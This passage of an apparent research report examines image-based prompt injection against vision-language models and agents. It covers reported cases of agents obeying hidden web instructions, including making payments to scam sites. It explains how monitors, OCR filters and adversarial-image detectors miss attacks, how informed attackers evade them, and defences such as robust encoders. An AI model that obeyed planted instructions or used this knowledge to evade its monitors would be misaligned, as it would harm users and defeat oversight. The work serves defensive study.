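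No published experiment appears to have tested whether a planted image can make a model misread an industrial control screen or plant drawing. The closest evidence comes from tests with ordinary websites and altered photographs. Agents using the websites often followed instructions that appeared on the screen. Small pixel changes to the photographs often disguised an object, but they tended to fail when the question directed the model to readable text. Since a control screen consists largely of labels and numbers, written instructions might work better there than pixel changes, for instance in a maintenance note that the screen displays.

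An attacker who could freely alter a control screen would already be deep inside the plant's network and would have less need to deceive an assistant. Drawings are more exposed than control screens because they pass between suppliers, contractors and the plant. Researchers have also begun to use image recognition to generate control code. *From Code Generator to Engineering Companion* (2026), which presents a programming agent that takes account of the plant around it, cites a 2024 workshop paper by Koziolek on this method.

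NVIDIA describes an agent system that Foxconn is building to give plant managers answers and action plans. The system connects to sensors and machine signals, so it can receive at least some measurements as data instead of reading them from a picture. This would remove one opportunity for an image-based attack, but the same data could still be attacked in other ways.

CISA and its partners advise training staff to check AI output against other sources, including vibration and temperature sensors, voltage readings and their own senses. For example, an operator can compare an assistant's answer with a separate pressure gauge, which a malicious image can't affect. The agencies also warn that people who rely heavily on AI may miss safety information when the AI misses it, and may lose the skill to run equipment by hand.

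### An engineering agent that alters software

A programmable logic controller is a small industrial computer that reads sensors and switches equipment such as pumps and motors. Engineers write its program on an ordinary computer, then load it onto the controller. If an agent writes that program, a picture the agent reads in the office could affect a machine that has no camera.

Companies already use such agents. Siemens sells one that plans and carries out engineering tasks, including programming controllers and building the screens that operators use, and checks its own work. Siemens says more than 100 companies in 19 countries use it. It is unclear whether the agent accepts images.

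No published experiment appears to have used a planted image to make an agent insert harmful controller code. DeepKeep claims that a picture led coding models to add an administrator login, but to ordinary software rather than controller code. *Downsides of Smartness Across Edge-Cloud Continuum in Modern Industry* (2026) reports that text-based prompt injection sometimes introduced unsafe commands into code that language models wrote for industrial systems, but this account is second-hand and gives no success rate. According to the same source, the models often produced code that failed to compile or lacked safety components even without an attack.

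Automatic checks catch some of these errors. Kersting and Rummel (2025), in *Vendor-Aware Industrial Agents*, describe a coding assistant that compiles its program in the chat window and corrects faults. But compiling only checks that a program follows the rules of the programming language, so a program that stops a pump at the wrong water level can still compile. *Downsides of Smartness* also describes a system in which adding formal verification, a mathematical check that a program meets stated requirements, raised the rate of successful code generation from 50% to 72%. This check would stop a planted change only if the change broke a written requirement.

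Even access to a controller doesn't guarantee physical damage. *PLCBench* (2026), a framework for testing whether language-model agents can attack real controllers, explains that a valid command may not affect the process, or may be too weak to keep it in a dangerous state. The controller's own program may also overwrite the command. For example, if an attacker changes a pump's speed once, the program may restore the correct speed a fraction of a second later. Altering the program would be more serious because it would then keep repeating the wrong command, even after someone deleted the image that caused the change.

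### What Stuxnet required

Stuxnet, the best-known case of industrial sabotage by software, was discovered in 2010. It damaged uranium-enrichment centrifuges at Natanz in Iran by changing their speed while operators saw recordings of normal readings. The plant's control network had no direct internet connection, so the attackers used carriers such as USB sticks to get the software inside. Stuxnet exploited several previously unknown flaws in Windows and used stolen digital certificates to look legitimate. It interfered with the machinery only if it found a particular arrangement of Siemens controllers and motor drives.

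The attackers therefore needed a way into an isolated network, detailed knowledge of one plant's equipment, and an understanding of how centrifuges fail. They also had to hide the damage from the operators long enough for the sabotage to work.

A planted image could make it easier for an attacker to get instructions into an engineering office. If an AI agent reads a supplier's drawing that contains the attacker's instruction, the instruction arrives through normal business, without a USB stick or a flaw in Windows. The attacker would still need to know which controller to target and which speed breaks a centrifuge. An agent with access to the plant's files might supply part of that knowledge, but nobody has shown this with an image.

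Image-based attacks could also help a saboteur indirectly, by leaking information about a plant. CISA and its partners describe network diagrams, logic diagrams and safety information as having high and lasting value to attackers. Rehberger and Trail of Bits have already used images to make AI products send private data to an outsider. An attack that leaked a plant's diagrams would reach only the third level of severity, but it could provide the knowledge for a conventional attack at the fourth.

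*PLCBench* also cites Triton, malware that attackers used against a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia in 2017. They targeted the controllers of the plant's safety system, which has the same purpose as an interlock. Their interference made the safety system shut the plant down, and the resulting investigation exposed them. The case shows why the 0.09% accident rate in the example depends on the attacker being unable to disable the interlock. Otherwise, the rate would rise to 88%.

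### Official guidance

CISA and its partners published their guidance on 3 December 2025. The group includes three US bodies and agencies from Australia, Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. They write that AI such as language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in operational technology, because the models are unreliable and may invent plausible but false information. They list prompt injection separately, as a cybersecurity risk that could affect safety or damage the plant's systems. Their advice on safety decisions would therefore apply even without the threat of image-based attacks.

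Several of their recommendations break the chain at the third or fourth condition:

- **Control.** AI should have limited active control of equipment unless a person is involved. Where it changes control programs, the plant should add safety limits, readings from other sensors, or points at which a person can intervene.
- **Data flow.** The plant should send data out to the AI system without giving that system a permanent way in. A planted picture could still mislead the model, but the wrong answer would need another route back to the machines.
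- **Fallback.** Processes that use AI should be able to return to conventional automation or manual operation, and operators should be able to switch AI features off.

Human approval is the weakest of these protections against a planted image, because the person may see the same misleading drawing or trust the assistant's account of it. The agencies note that false alarms from AI can also distract operators and lead to further mistakes. They warn that an AI system with direct control can make a problem worse before operators notice.

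The guidance is voluntary, and its account of where industry uses language models may be out of date, since companies now sell agents that write controller programs and manage groups of robots. The agencies expected vendors to build more AI into industrial devices, and they advise plant owners to require suppliers to disclose which AI features a product contains and where its models run.

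## Attacks observed outside the laboratory

Experiments can show that an attack works, but not whether anyone uses it. Since late 2025, several groups have searched web pages for instructions that people had planted for AI systems. They found thousands. Almost all were text, but the groups had searched for text.

### Searches of the public web

In April 2026, Google published the results of a search for prompt injections in Common Crawl, a public archive that adds a snapshot of 2 to 3 billion web pages each month. Google first used a program to find pages that contained common injection phrases. Most of these pages were articles about prompt injection, so Google then used Gemini to check whether each phrase fitted the subject of its page or looked out of place, and people reviewed the results.

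Google repeated the search on several snapshots and found that malicious injections, which try to steal data or destroy files, rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Google did not publish the underlying numbers, so the rise could have been from 50 cases to 66 or from 5,000 to 6,600. Most of the instructions it found were pranks, advertising, guidance for AI summaries or attempts to keep AI agents away. Even the malicious ones mostly looked like experiments by individual website owners. Google saw no significant use of the data-theft techniques that security researchers had published in 2025.

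Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, give the numbers that Google left out. They searched about half of the October 2025 snapshot, or 1.2 billion web addresses, for 3,963 phrases and confirmed injections on 9,676 pages, about eight in every million. Including cases from two services that scan internet-connected servers, they collected 15,387 injections and sorted them by apparent aim, though some had more than one.

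| Apparent aim | Injections |
|---|---|
| Disrupt the AI system, mostly by making it write nonsense | 8,894 |
| Protect personal information or copyrighted material | 4,093 |
| Find out whether a visitor is an AI system | 3,096 |
| Replace the system's task, for no clear purpose | 2,632 |
| Promote a product, website or person | 1,521 |
| Steal data | 13 |

Many of the people who wrote the injections were therefore defending their sites against AI systems that collect their content. About two thirds of the pages with an archived copy from a year earlier already contained an injection then.

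Khodayari and colleagues then tested whether the instructions worked. They gave 13 models 100 of the pages in four formats and asked for a summary each time. Small open models followed the instructions most often, in 8% of cases when they received a page as plain text. Commercial models did so in 0.6% of cases across all formats. The models had no tools in this test, so the rates do not measure how often an agent would take a harmful action.

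### Criminals, pranksters and site owners

Sewani's *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild* describes a smaller search by the security firm Forcepoint. The firm looked for four phrases, such as "If you are an LLM", and Sewani analysed ten live pages that contained planted instructions. Several of the instructions read like jokes. One was to write a poem about corn, another was to add the word "cows" to summaries, and a third appeared in a code comment labelled "AI funnies". The most serious was for an agent to send $5,000 through PayPal.

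Sewani concludes that every case ends with an AI system carrying out a real action, but he documents no system that did so. He also takes the repeated wording on different sites as a sign of organised tools, though people copying a well-known joke would produce the same pattern. Khodayari and colleagues found even more repetition, with 54 templates accounting for 95% of their cases, but saw no evidence of coordination.

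The security firms' findings also overlap, so adding up their cases would count some sites twice. *Fooling AI Agents*, published in March 2026 by Unit 42, the research group of Palo Alto Networks, had already described the page that asked for $5,000. It also covers a page about running shoes that appears on a later list by Zscaler, another security firm.

Zscaler's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* documents the clearest criminal cases, two campaigns in July 2026. In the first, a fake documentation site for a programming library told AI agents to fix an error by buying a $3 licence key. This instruction was in parts of the page that visitors would not see, but the site also offered the same false purchase to human developers. In the second, a copy of DeBank, a service for tracking cryptocurrency holdings, contained hidden text telling models to recommend the copy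 as the official site.

Zscaler built an agent that could browse and make payments, then tested it on the first site with 26 models. Four paid: two Llama models, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Zscaler calls this "measurable real-world impact", but the test used no real money. The agent also had no spending limit, because the firm wanted to measure the greatest possible exposure. The criminals' cryptocurrency account had received payments, but for larger amounts than the site requested. Zscaler suggests that these payments came from earlier attacks.

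No model accepted the fake DeBank site as genuine when the real one was also available for comparison. Without the real site, GPT-5.4 accepted the fake when it appeared among other sources, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted it when it appeared alone.

An incident database can make such findings look more serious than they are. OECD's *AI Agents Manipulated by Hidden Web Prompts to Make Fraudulent Payments* (2026), an entry in the organisation's monitor of AI incidents, states that the two campaigns caused financial losses. The summary is labelled as AI-generated, and Zscaler's own account includes no confirmed loss by anyone's agent.

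### A scam page that drew its instructions

The known case closest to a criminal attack through an image is a scam advertisement for "military glasses", which Unit 42 first reported in December 2025. The page contained a false discount, invented customer comments, and 24 attempts to get an AI system that checks advertisements to approve it.

Most of these attempts put text in the page's code but hid it from visitors. One had the browser draw the words as a picture when the page loaded. Unit 42 explains that some web scrapers would still extract those words through text recognition. A model working from a screenshot might also be able to read such a picture if the words were visible in it.

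Whoever built the page had numbered and labelled the methods in its code. They apparently included the picture because it was easy to add, not because the text methods had failed. Unit 42 knows of no confirmed case of such an attack succeeding against an advertisement checker in real use, although its article also describes prompt injection as "actively weaponized".

Unit 42 was concerned about pictures of instructions, and it opens its article by asking AI agents not to run text recognition on its screenshots of the planted text.

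### No confirmed sabotage or misinformation campaign

A web search and a news search on 4 December 2026 for image-based attacks in real use found only demonstrations by researchers and security firms. They found no confirmed case in which criminals or a state used an image against a vision-language model to sabotage a plant or spread misinformation. These general searches did not cover the specialist databases of AI incidents and software vulnerabilities, or AI companies' reports on the misuse of their models, so they may have missed a case recorded there.

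News coverage can easily make these demonstrations look like real attacks. *Researchers hid a prompt injection inside a PNG* (Sood, July 2026) reported that an ordinary-looking image file could lead AI coding assistants to expose sensitive data. Ferra.ru's *Исследователи спрятали вредоносные инструкции для ИИ в обычной картинке*, a Russian report on what appears to be the same research, adds that the instruction took effect only later, when a developer asked for something unrelated, such as a new feature. Some tools followed the instruction and others refused, and the result depended more on the tool than on the model inside it. DeepKeep's picture in a code repository was also the company's own test. OffSeq's *Attackers Could Exploit AI Vision Models Using Imperceptible Image Changes*, a threat-database entry on research by the network company Cisco, lists no known use by attackers, which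 means only that nobody had reported any.

### What a search for planted images would require

The large web searches could not have found instructions that existed only in images. Google searched page code and plain text, and Khodayari and colleagues state that their method does not capture attacks through images. They warn that they may therefore understate the risk to agents that work from screenshots.

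Anyone searching for such attacks would first have to collect the pictures, because Common Crawl mainly stores the code and text of pages. They would also have to open the pages in a browser, since some words appear only once the browser renders the page. They would then run text recognition on each picture at full size and again after shrinking it in the ways that different products do. Otherwise they would miss pictures like those from Trail of Bits, whose instructions become legible only at the smaller size.

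Text recognition would not detect pixel changes that form no words. Cisco found that models were more likely to follow the instructions in distorted pictures of text when the pictures' embeddings were close to those of known injections, and suggests that this similarity could be a useful signal. But it would not help detect authority laundering, because the pictures used for that contain no instruction. A searcher would have to show that a model interprets the picture differently from a person, and then decide whether somebody intended this.

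The text search by Khodayari and colleagues gives a starting point for estimating how much time and data a similar search of pictures would need. They used 50 parallel workers (separate computing processes) for about four weeks to collect around 200 tebibytes of data from 1.2 billion pages, or about 0.1 seconds of one worker's time per page. Suppose, for illustration, that each page has ten pictures of 100 kilobytes and that checking a picture takes one second. The same pages would then have 12 billion pictures, with more than five times the data of the text search, and 50 workers would need about 7.6 years to check them.

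A random sample would be much cheaper. At the same speed, 50 workers could check the pictures on one million pages in just over two days. If a random sample of n pages contains no attack, then with 95% confidence

attack rate < 3/n

so an empty sample of one million pages would put the rate below about three pages per million. That would be enough to show that planted images were rarer than planted text, which Khodayari and colleagues found on about eight pages per million. It would reveal little about a criminal who had prepared a single picture for a single company. The calculation also assumes that the program recognises every attack it meets.

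Even a complete search of the public web would miss many places where an attacker might use a picture, such as email attachments, job applications and private code repositories. Google's search also left out most social media.

### Two explanations for the silence

The lack of confirmed cases has two plausible explanations. Attackers may have easier methods, or nobody may be looking in the right places. How much the silence proves depends on how likely observers were to find and report an attack. If p is the probability, judged beforehand, that such attacks are taking place, and d is the probability that observers would have reported them if they were, then the probability after hearing nothing is

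p(1 − d) / (1 − pd)

Suppose the prior probability that attacks have occurred is 50%. An absence of reports lowers it to about 9% if observers would have had a 90% chance of reporting the attacks, but only to about 47% if they would have had a 10% chance.

There is good evidence that attackers have easier methods than image attacks. Ordinary page code can also hide an instruction from people, and Khodayari and colleagues classed about 87% of the injections they found as invisible to a visitor. Criminals also put text injections in emails. In *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails*, Mascellino (2026) reported on 7 October that the security firm Barracuda had found phishing emails designed to manipulate both the recipient and the recipient's AI assistant. Google rarely saw attackers use even the published text methods for stealing data, so it would be surprising if many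 of them were calculating pixel changes.

People who want to spread false claims can also use an easier method, which is to share fake images directly. Fake footage of the fighting between Israel and Iran circulated widely in 2025 without anyone having to deceive a model about what it showed. A fake picture can mislead anyone who sees it, while authority laundering reaches only people who ask a model about the picture or read its answer.

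Most of this evidence comes from searches that could find only text, so it cannot show how often attackers use images instead. The scam page is more informative because Unit 42 examined all of its methods, including the picture. But Unit 42 may have noticed the page only because it also contained suspicious text.

The large searches have limits, and there is also direct evidence that few people are looking for image-based attacks. Ferra.ru reports that many AI tools for checking code treat images as decoration and do not analyse them. *Visual prompt injection vulnerability bypasses AI guardrails* (Davison, 2026), the report on DeepKeep's test, describes the visual layer as largely overlooked, although DeepKeep has a commercial interest in that view. A victim might also mistake an attack for an ordinary model error.

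The two explanations can both be true. Planted images are probably absent from ordinary fraud because text methods are easier, and these criminals want to reach many victims with little effort. That reason applies much less to an attacker with one valuable target, who might choose an image because the target's filters check only text.

Google expects attacks to become more frequent and more sophisticated, because AI systems are now more valuable targets and attackers can use AI to automate their work. Images could also become more attractive to attackers if providers get better at blocking planted text.

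The absence of reported attacks is stronger evidence against a large misinformation campaign than against sabotage. A campaign has to reach the public, and journalists and researchers already study Grok's public answers. They might mistake a few manipulated answers for ordinary errors, but they would probably notice if a model repeatedly gave the same false answer about a widely shared picture. However, a factory whose inspection system passed a bad batch might blame the camera or the software, repair it and publish nothing. Investigators would also need the picture the model received, which the factory might not have kept.

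## Why images are hard to monitor

A monitor is a program or person that checks what goes into a model, what comes out of it, or what an agent does. The simplest way to monitor text is to search for suspicious phrases, which is how both Google and Khodayari et al. found planted instructions on web pages. Searching for phrases works poorly on images, and an attack through an image can also leave less evidence for later investigators.

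### The monitor and the model may see different things

A text filter checks only text, so if a user types a harmless question and attaches a picture that contains an instruction, the filter lets both through. In July 2026, the ASSET Research Group, a university team, published Ghostcommit, a demonstration in which automated code reviewers missed instructions placed in an image because they did not examine image files. *Ghostcommit attack hides malicious AI instructions in images* (2026), by the security company Malwarebytes, adds that human reviewers may also read the code and skip an attached picture. The same Claude Sonnet model followed the hidden instructions in two coding tools but refused in a third, Anthropic's Claude Code. A company therefore has to know which model each of its tools runs and which files the tool opens.

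People do not always review the code either. *On Autopilot?* (2026) studied pull requests, which are proposed changes to a software project. When people with no previous ownership of the code wrote pull requests with AI, project teams accepted about 80% of them without explicit review. Graphite sells code-review software, and its *13% of PRs are merged without review* reports that rate for active developers since 2023, using the company's data. The median developer in that data skipped review only 0.6% of the time. These percentages don't measure how often reviewers who looked at the code also opened the images.

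A monitor can run text recognition on each picture and pass the words to the filter, as OpenAI did with GPT-4V in 2023. This catches plainly written instructions. It is less likely to catch the faint lettering that Ding and colleagues combined with pixel changes. Text-recognition programs need legible letters, but several commercial models picked up the words anyway. The screen patches made by Aichberger and colleagues contain no letters. Text recognition can also lose the layout. It may turn a screenshot of an inbox into a run of words that no longer shows which came from a stranger's email and which from the user's software.

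Resizing can also leave the monitor and the model with different images. In Trail of Bits' image-scaling attack, the instruction became legible only after the provider's software shrank the picture, so a monitor that examined the full-size upload would have missed it. A monitor that shrinks images itself can lose text that the agent's model can read. Many detectors use CLIP encoders, whose standard versions take images of 224 by 224 pixels. Shrinking a 1,920 by 1,080 screenshot to that size leaves about 2% of the pixels, which would make small print illegible.

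The monitor should therefore examine exactly the pixels that the model receives. The company that runs the model can arrange this, but a customer who sends it images may have to imitate the company's resizing without being sure that the result is close enough.

### Altered pixels have no fixed signature

Antivirus programs can recognise known malicious files by checking them against a list. A list of known adversarial images would be much less useful, because an attacker can calculate a new one for every photograph, target and model. Even for the same photograph and target, starting the calculation from a different random point gives different pixels.

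Detectors therefore look for general traces of tampering, but the traces also vary. One of the simplest checks looks at the model's confidence in its best label, assuming that altering a picture makes that confidence unusual. *Detecting Adversarial Images through Response Profiles of Vision-Language Models* (Vashagh and Razavi-Far, 2026) tested this check on three public collections of small photographs. As in the PatchGuard tests, the score is the chance of ranking an altered picture as more suspicious than a clean one, and guessing gives 50%. With the same attack method and version of CLIP each time, the check scored almost 100% on the first collection, 70% on the second and 63% on the third, so a high score on one collection doesn't show that the check will work well on others.

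### A misread picture may contain no instruction

Some monitors check a model's answer or written reasoning for signs that the model is no longer acting on its user's behalf. GPT-4o's contradictory explanation in the hallway trial by Burbano and colleagues suggests that this can help against planted instructions.

Authority laundering leaves much less evidence for such a monitor to find. When a model mistakes Roaccutane for a prenatal supplement, its reasoning looks like reasoning about a real supplement. A monitor that read only the text would see a sensible question about pregnancy and a sensible reply.

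To find the error, the monitor has to recognise correctly what the picture shows. A second vision-language model can do this only if the alteration does not mislead it too. The pictures that Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues altered misled models from several companies, so a monitor from a different supplier may also be misled. A person would recognise the medicine at once, but people cannot check every picture.

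Long answers sometimes contain clues, such as Grok's praise for the "Air Jordan styling" of unbranded shoes. A monitor could compare each brand or name in the answer with the words that text recognition finds in the picture. But people often ask a model to identify something because it has no label, so many honest answers would fail this comparison.

### Logs may not keep the picture

An investigator who suspects an attack needs the picture as the model received it. A log with only the question, the answer and the name of the attached file can show that something odd happened, but not why. If the picture came from the web, the log might contain only its address, and the picture there may have changed since. Investigators can use a cryptographic fingerprint, a short code calculated from the file, to check that a recovered picture is the one the model received, but they can't reconstruct the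 picture from the fingerprint.

Even the original file may not be enough, because an investigator also needs to know which program resized it and with which settings. If the provider has updated that program since the incident, the hidden text may no longer appear when the investigator resizes the file again. For an agent, the log would also have to match each screenshot to the action that followed it.

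Incomplete logs are already a problem in ordinary software security. The newsletter tl;dr sec describes a checklist for investigating attacks on four code-hosting platforms, including GitHub and GitLab. By default, all four delete their logs too soon for most investigations, and GitHub's logs omit the network address a request came from unless the customer turns this on. These logs are short lines of text. Images take up far more space, so a company has a stronger reason to delete them early or never store them.

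### Ten attacks among ten million images

Even a detector that is right almost every time can produce mostly false alarms if attacks are rare. Suppose a service processes 10 million images a day and 10 of them are malicious. Its detector catches 95% of the malicious images and wrongly flags 0.1% of the others:

true alarms = 0.95 × 10 = 9.5

false alarms = 0.001 × 9,999,990 ≈ 10,000

On an average day, the staff would get about 10,000 false alarms and 9 or 10 true ones. In general, if r is the share of images that are malicious, d the share of those that the detector catches and f the share of harmless images that it flags, then

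P(malicious | alarm) = d·r / (d·r + f·(1 − r))

which in this example is 0.095%, or about one alarm in 1,050. Catching every attack instead of 95% would hardly change this. For half the alarms to be genuine, the detector could flag only about one harmless image in a million, a thousand times fewer than in the example. Proving that it was that good would also take a large test. Even with no false alarm at all, the developers would need about three million harmless images to be 95% confident that the rate was below one in a million.

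The number of malicious images in the example is invented, but a study of text suggests that such low rates are realistic. According to Head Topics' *GitHubに「人には見えない隠し文字」 小型AIの操作狙うものも……1億4500万件を調査*, a Japanese news summary, researchers from the security firm Radware and the Technion in Israel examined 145 million items on GitHub for hidden text aimed at AI systems. They found it in 2,281 items, 43 of them malicious, or about 0.3 malicious items per million. On that collection, the detector in the example would find 41 of the 43 attacks and raise about 145,000 false alarms.

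A second difficulty is that hidden instructions are often legitimate. About two thirds of the 2,281 hidden texts came from development teams who used invisible comments to instruct their own AI agents or divide work between them. Even a perfect detector of hidden instructions would have been wrong about the writer's intentions 98% of the time if it had treated each one as an attack.

According to tl;dr sec's summary, Joshua Waldrep of PipeLab argues that a detector's low false-alarm rate is meaningless if the harmless examples in the test never look like attacks. A test set of pet and landscape photos would be too easy, because real users also send pages from manuals, slides from lectures on prompt injection, and screenshots with instructions to enter a password and click "Continue". Articles about prompt injection, which are harmless but resemble attacks, caused the same problem in Google's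 search for planted text.

An attack that a detector misses doesn't always cause harm. The Radware and Technion researchers tried the 43 malicious texts on five models. Four never followed them, and the fifth followed eight. The fifth was a small, fast model of the kind companies use to sort large numbers of bug reports. A company could lower its risk more by replacing the small model than by improving a detector that already catches 95%.

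### Detectors and attackers who know about them

Developers usually test a detector first on existing attacks, but an attacker who knows about the detector can design an image to evade it. In 2017, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner examined ten published methods for detecting adversarial images and defeated all ten. The methods were for image classifiers, years before chatbots accepted pictures, but the result changed what researchers accept as evidence that a detector works. A high score against attackers who don't know about a detector shows only that it can recognise past attacks.

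Vashagh and Razavi-Far tested their own detector both against attackers who didn't know about it and against attackers who did. It starts from the idea that an attacker may change the label CLIP gives a picture without making everything else about the picture look normal to CLIP. The detector compares each picture with 70 general phrases about animals, vehicles, people, food, objects, scenes and plants. If z is the picture's embedding and Z a table with the embedding of one phrase in each row, then

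s = Z·z

is a list of 70 numbers that give the picture's similarity to each phrase. An ordinary photograph of a ship should be close to several phrases about vehicles and water, and phrases with related meanings should get similar numbers.

The detector reduces this list to 43 measurements, including the average similarity for each group of phrases, the disagreement between related phrases, and the distance from values typical of clean photographs. It then slightly shifts or blurs the picture, or adjusts its contrast, and measures how much the 70 numbers change. A small neural network turns all of this into one score. Of the additions to the basic measurements, the test with slightly changed pictures helped most.

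When the detector was tested on the kind of attack it had trained on, it scored between 91% and almost 100% on the ranking measure, depending on the attack, the photographs and the version of CLIP. When it had trained on one attack and was tested on four others, it still scored between 90% and almost 100%. On one of the three collections, though, the simple confidence check did better in 6 of 15 comparisons.

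The scores were clearly lower when the attacker knew about the detector:

| Attack method | First collection, unaware attacker | First collection, informed attacker | Second collection, unaware attacker | Second collection, informed attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD (projected gradient descent) | 98.9% | 82.4% | 98.0% | 86.0% |
| CW (smallest effective change) | 99.6% | 78.6% | 98.2% | 81.4% |
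| Flow (slight warping of the picture) | 99.9% | 76.9% | 99.5% | 84.1% |

Vashagh and Razavi-Far say the method's score of 77% shows that it can still tell clean pictures from altered ones to a substantial degree. Four older methods, based on distances between embeddings, averaged 65–75% under the same conditions. But a score of 77% means that in almost a quarter of random pairs of one clean and one altered picture, the method rated the clean one as more suspicious.

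In one test with an attacker who didn't know about the detector, it caught 92.85% of altered pictures and flagged 5% of clean ones. At that setting, the service with 10 million images a day would get 500,000 false alarms and 9 true ones daily. The detector could flag fewer clean pictures, but it would then miss more attacks. The paper gives no comparable catch rate for attackers who know about the detector.

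The experiments also covered only CLIP-style models that choose between labels, not chatbots or pictures with hidden commands. A photograph of a clearly written instruction might go undetected, because its pixels are normal. A service would need one detector for altered pixels and another for planted text, and the false alarms of both would add up.

Other recent detectors are built for models that write answers. *Learning to Detect Unknown Jailbreak Attacks in Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) presents a detector meant to recognise types of jailbreak it did not meet in training, and tests it on five existing methods, including the altered pictures of Qi and colleagues. All five are older than the detector, so none was designed to get past it. The tests therefore measure how well it copes with unfamiliar attacks, which is easier than coping with an attacker who knows how the detector works.

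*VALD* (2026) describes a detector that needs no training. A quick first stage passes most clean images. The second stage makes several slightly changed versions of each remaining image, collects the model's answers about them, and keeps what the answers have in common. This works if the attack affects only some versions. If the model makes the same mistake about every version, the method keeps the mistake. The paper reports such a failure with a very noisy picture of two motorcycles. A picture made for authority laundering would cause the same problem if its false identity survived the changes. The paper's other stated limitation is that the first stage lets more attacks through as it passes more images. It does not list attackers who know about the detector as a limitation, and its claim of leading accuracy may not hold against them.

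### What closer monitoring costs

Running a small detector takes little computing power. The full version of Vashagh and Razavi-Far's detector needs about 30 milliseconds per image on a powerful graphics chip, so four such chips could check 10 million images a day. The full version takes five times as long as the simple confidence check because it passes four versions of the picture through the encoder.

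Having people review alarms is far more expensive. If an employee needed one minute for each alarm, 10,000 alarms would take 167 hours, or a full working day for about 21 people. With 500,000 alarms, it would take more than 1,000 people. Reviewers would also see real attacks so rarely that they might stop expecting them. A service could instead respond automatically, for instance by refusing the image or asking the user for confirmation. One wrong refusal in 1,000 images would be a minor nuisance for someone who uploads photographs occasionally.

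An agent that takes a screenshot at every step multiplies the problem. If f is the rate of false alarms per image and a task takes n screenshots, the chance of at least one false alarm is

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

In a task with 50 screenshots, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 5% if the detector wrongly flags 0.1% of images, and 92% if it wrongly flags 5%. This calculation assumes that the screenshots are independent, but consecutive screenshots look similar, so false alarms would probably cluster, interrupting some tasks repeatedly and others not at all. Users who had to approve a harmless step in every other task might soon approve everything.

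A more capable monitor, such as a second vision-language model, is slower and more expensive. By Anthropic's formula, a screenshot of 1,920 by 1,080 pixels is 69 × 39 = 2,691 tokens. A monitor that counted tokens the same way would have to process about 135,000 for 50 screenshots, on top of those the agent processes. If each check took two seconds and the agent waited for it, the task would take 100 seconds longer. If the agent carried on while the monitor worked, it might send an email before the warning arrived.

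Combining a quick check with a slow one, as *VALD* does, saves most of this time. If the quick check takes 30 milliseconds and passes 5% of screenshots on to the two-second check, the average delay is

0.03 + 0.05 × 2 = 0.13 seconds

or 6.5 seconds for the task. The saving has a price, because the slow check never sees an attack that the quick one has missed. If the quick check catches 93% of attacks and the slow one 95% of those it receives, together they catch about 88%.

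The privacy risk of storing screenshots is harder to quantify. A screenshot shows everything on the screen, including messages from people who never agreed to let an AI company read them. It can also show the signed-in bank and email accounts that worried Chaikin and Sahib. A company that stored every screenshot to investigate attacks would accumulate bank balances and private messages worth stealing.

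The company could reduce this risk by checking screenshots on the user's device, or by storing only those that a detector flags. Storing only flagged images would also save space, since 10 million images a day at half a megabyte each would fill about 450 terabytes in 90 days. But the company would then have deleted the images from attacks that the detector missed, which are the ones investigators most need to study.

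## Tests of ways to resist attacks and limit damage

Detectors are meant to catch malicious images before they do harm. Developers can also make the model harder to mislead, or restrict what a misled model can do. These restrictions still work when an attack succeeds, but only against harm caused by the model's actions.

### Training an encoder on altered pictures

In adversarial training, developers attack a model while they train it and correct it each time the attack works. Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Robust CLIP*, did this to the CLIP encoder that LLaVA and similar models use. If F₀ is the original encoder, F the copy in training, x a picture and x′ an altered version of it, the training adjusts F to

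minimise max ‖F(x′) − F₀(x)‖², with |x′ᵢ − xᵢ| ≤ ε for every value i

For each picture, projected gradient descent first finds the pixel changes that move the embedding furthest from its original position, which is the maximum in the formula. The training then changes the encoder so that even this altered picture gets nearly the same embedding as the original. Unaltered pictures also keep roughly their old embeddings, so a developer can put the new encoder into LLaVA without retraining the language part. The extra training took about 0.2% of the computing power of CLIP's original training.

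To test the defence, the researchers tried to make LLaVA-1.5 write six exact sentences, including "Vaccines are dangerous" and a command to send an email, using 25 pictures for each sentence. They calculated the pixel changes against the protected model, so the attacker knew about the defence. They also measured how often LLaVA answered ordinary questions correctly. The columns show the budget used in training.

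| Test | Original encoder | Trained at 2/255 | Trained at 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker's exact sentence, pictures altered by up to 4/255 | 100% | 2% | 0% |
| Correct answers about unaltered pictures | 74.5% | 71.7% | 68.3% |
| Correct answers about pictures altered by up to 4/255 | 0% | 23.0% | 30.5% |
| Correct answers about text in unaltered pictures | 37.1% | 31.9% | 27.6% |
| Correct answers about text in pictures altered by up to 4/255 | 0% | 9.1% | 10.9% |

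Schlarmann and colleagues claim in their abstract that hidden attacks on users through manipulated images "are no longer possible" with their encoder. The table supports this for attacks that try to make the model output an exact sentence, within the tested limit on changes to the image. But an attacker who only wanted LLaVA to be wrong could still cut its number of correct answers by more than half. The protected model was also worse at reading text when nobody attacked it, which would matter for invoices and screenshots. When the encoder was used to classify a set of satellite pictures, its accuracy fell from 62.6% to 18.3%.

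Protection against jailbreaks was weaker. When the picture was unaltered, LLaVA complied with 12 of 40 harmful requests with the original encoder and 13 with the robust one. When the picture was altered by up to 16/255, it complied with 24 requests with the original encoder and 15 with the robust one. At up to 64/255, the figures were 36 and 23. The researchers warn that stronger jailbreak methods might work better against the robust encoder.

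Attack images calculated against a model with the ordinary CLIP encoder hardly affected models with the robust one. This matters for authority laundering, which depends on such transfer between models. However, Schlarmann and colleagues published their robust encoders, so an attacker can include them when calculating the images. *Quality Text, Robust Vision* (2025) criticises the attacks that earlier methods used during training and proposes using text to guide it.

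Adversarial training of this kind does not protect against instructions written plainly in an image, because an encoder that represents the words accurately still passes their content to the language model.

### Damaging the picture before the model reads it

Calculated pixel changes are often fragile, as the tests of ImageProtector with random noise showed. *Safeguarding Vision-Language Models Against Patched Visual Prompt Injectors* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2024) introduced SmoothVLM, which uses this fragility to counter altered patches. The method makes several copies of a picture, blacks out a random selection of pixels in each, asks the model about every copy and returns an answer that agrees with the majority.

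Suppose the attack fails on any one copy with probability α. With N copies, the chance that it fails on at least half of them is

P = Σ C(N, k) · αᵏ · (1 − α)ᴺ⁻ᵏ, summed from k = N/2 to N

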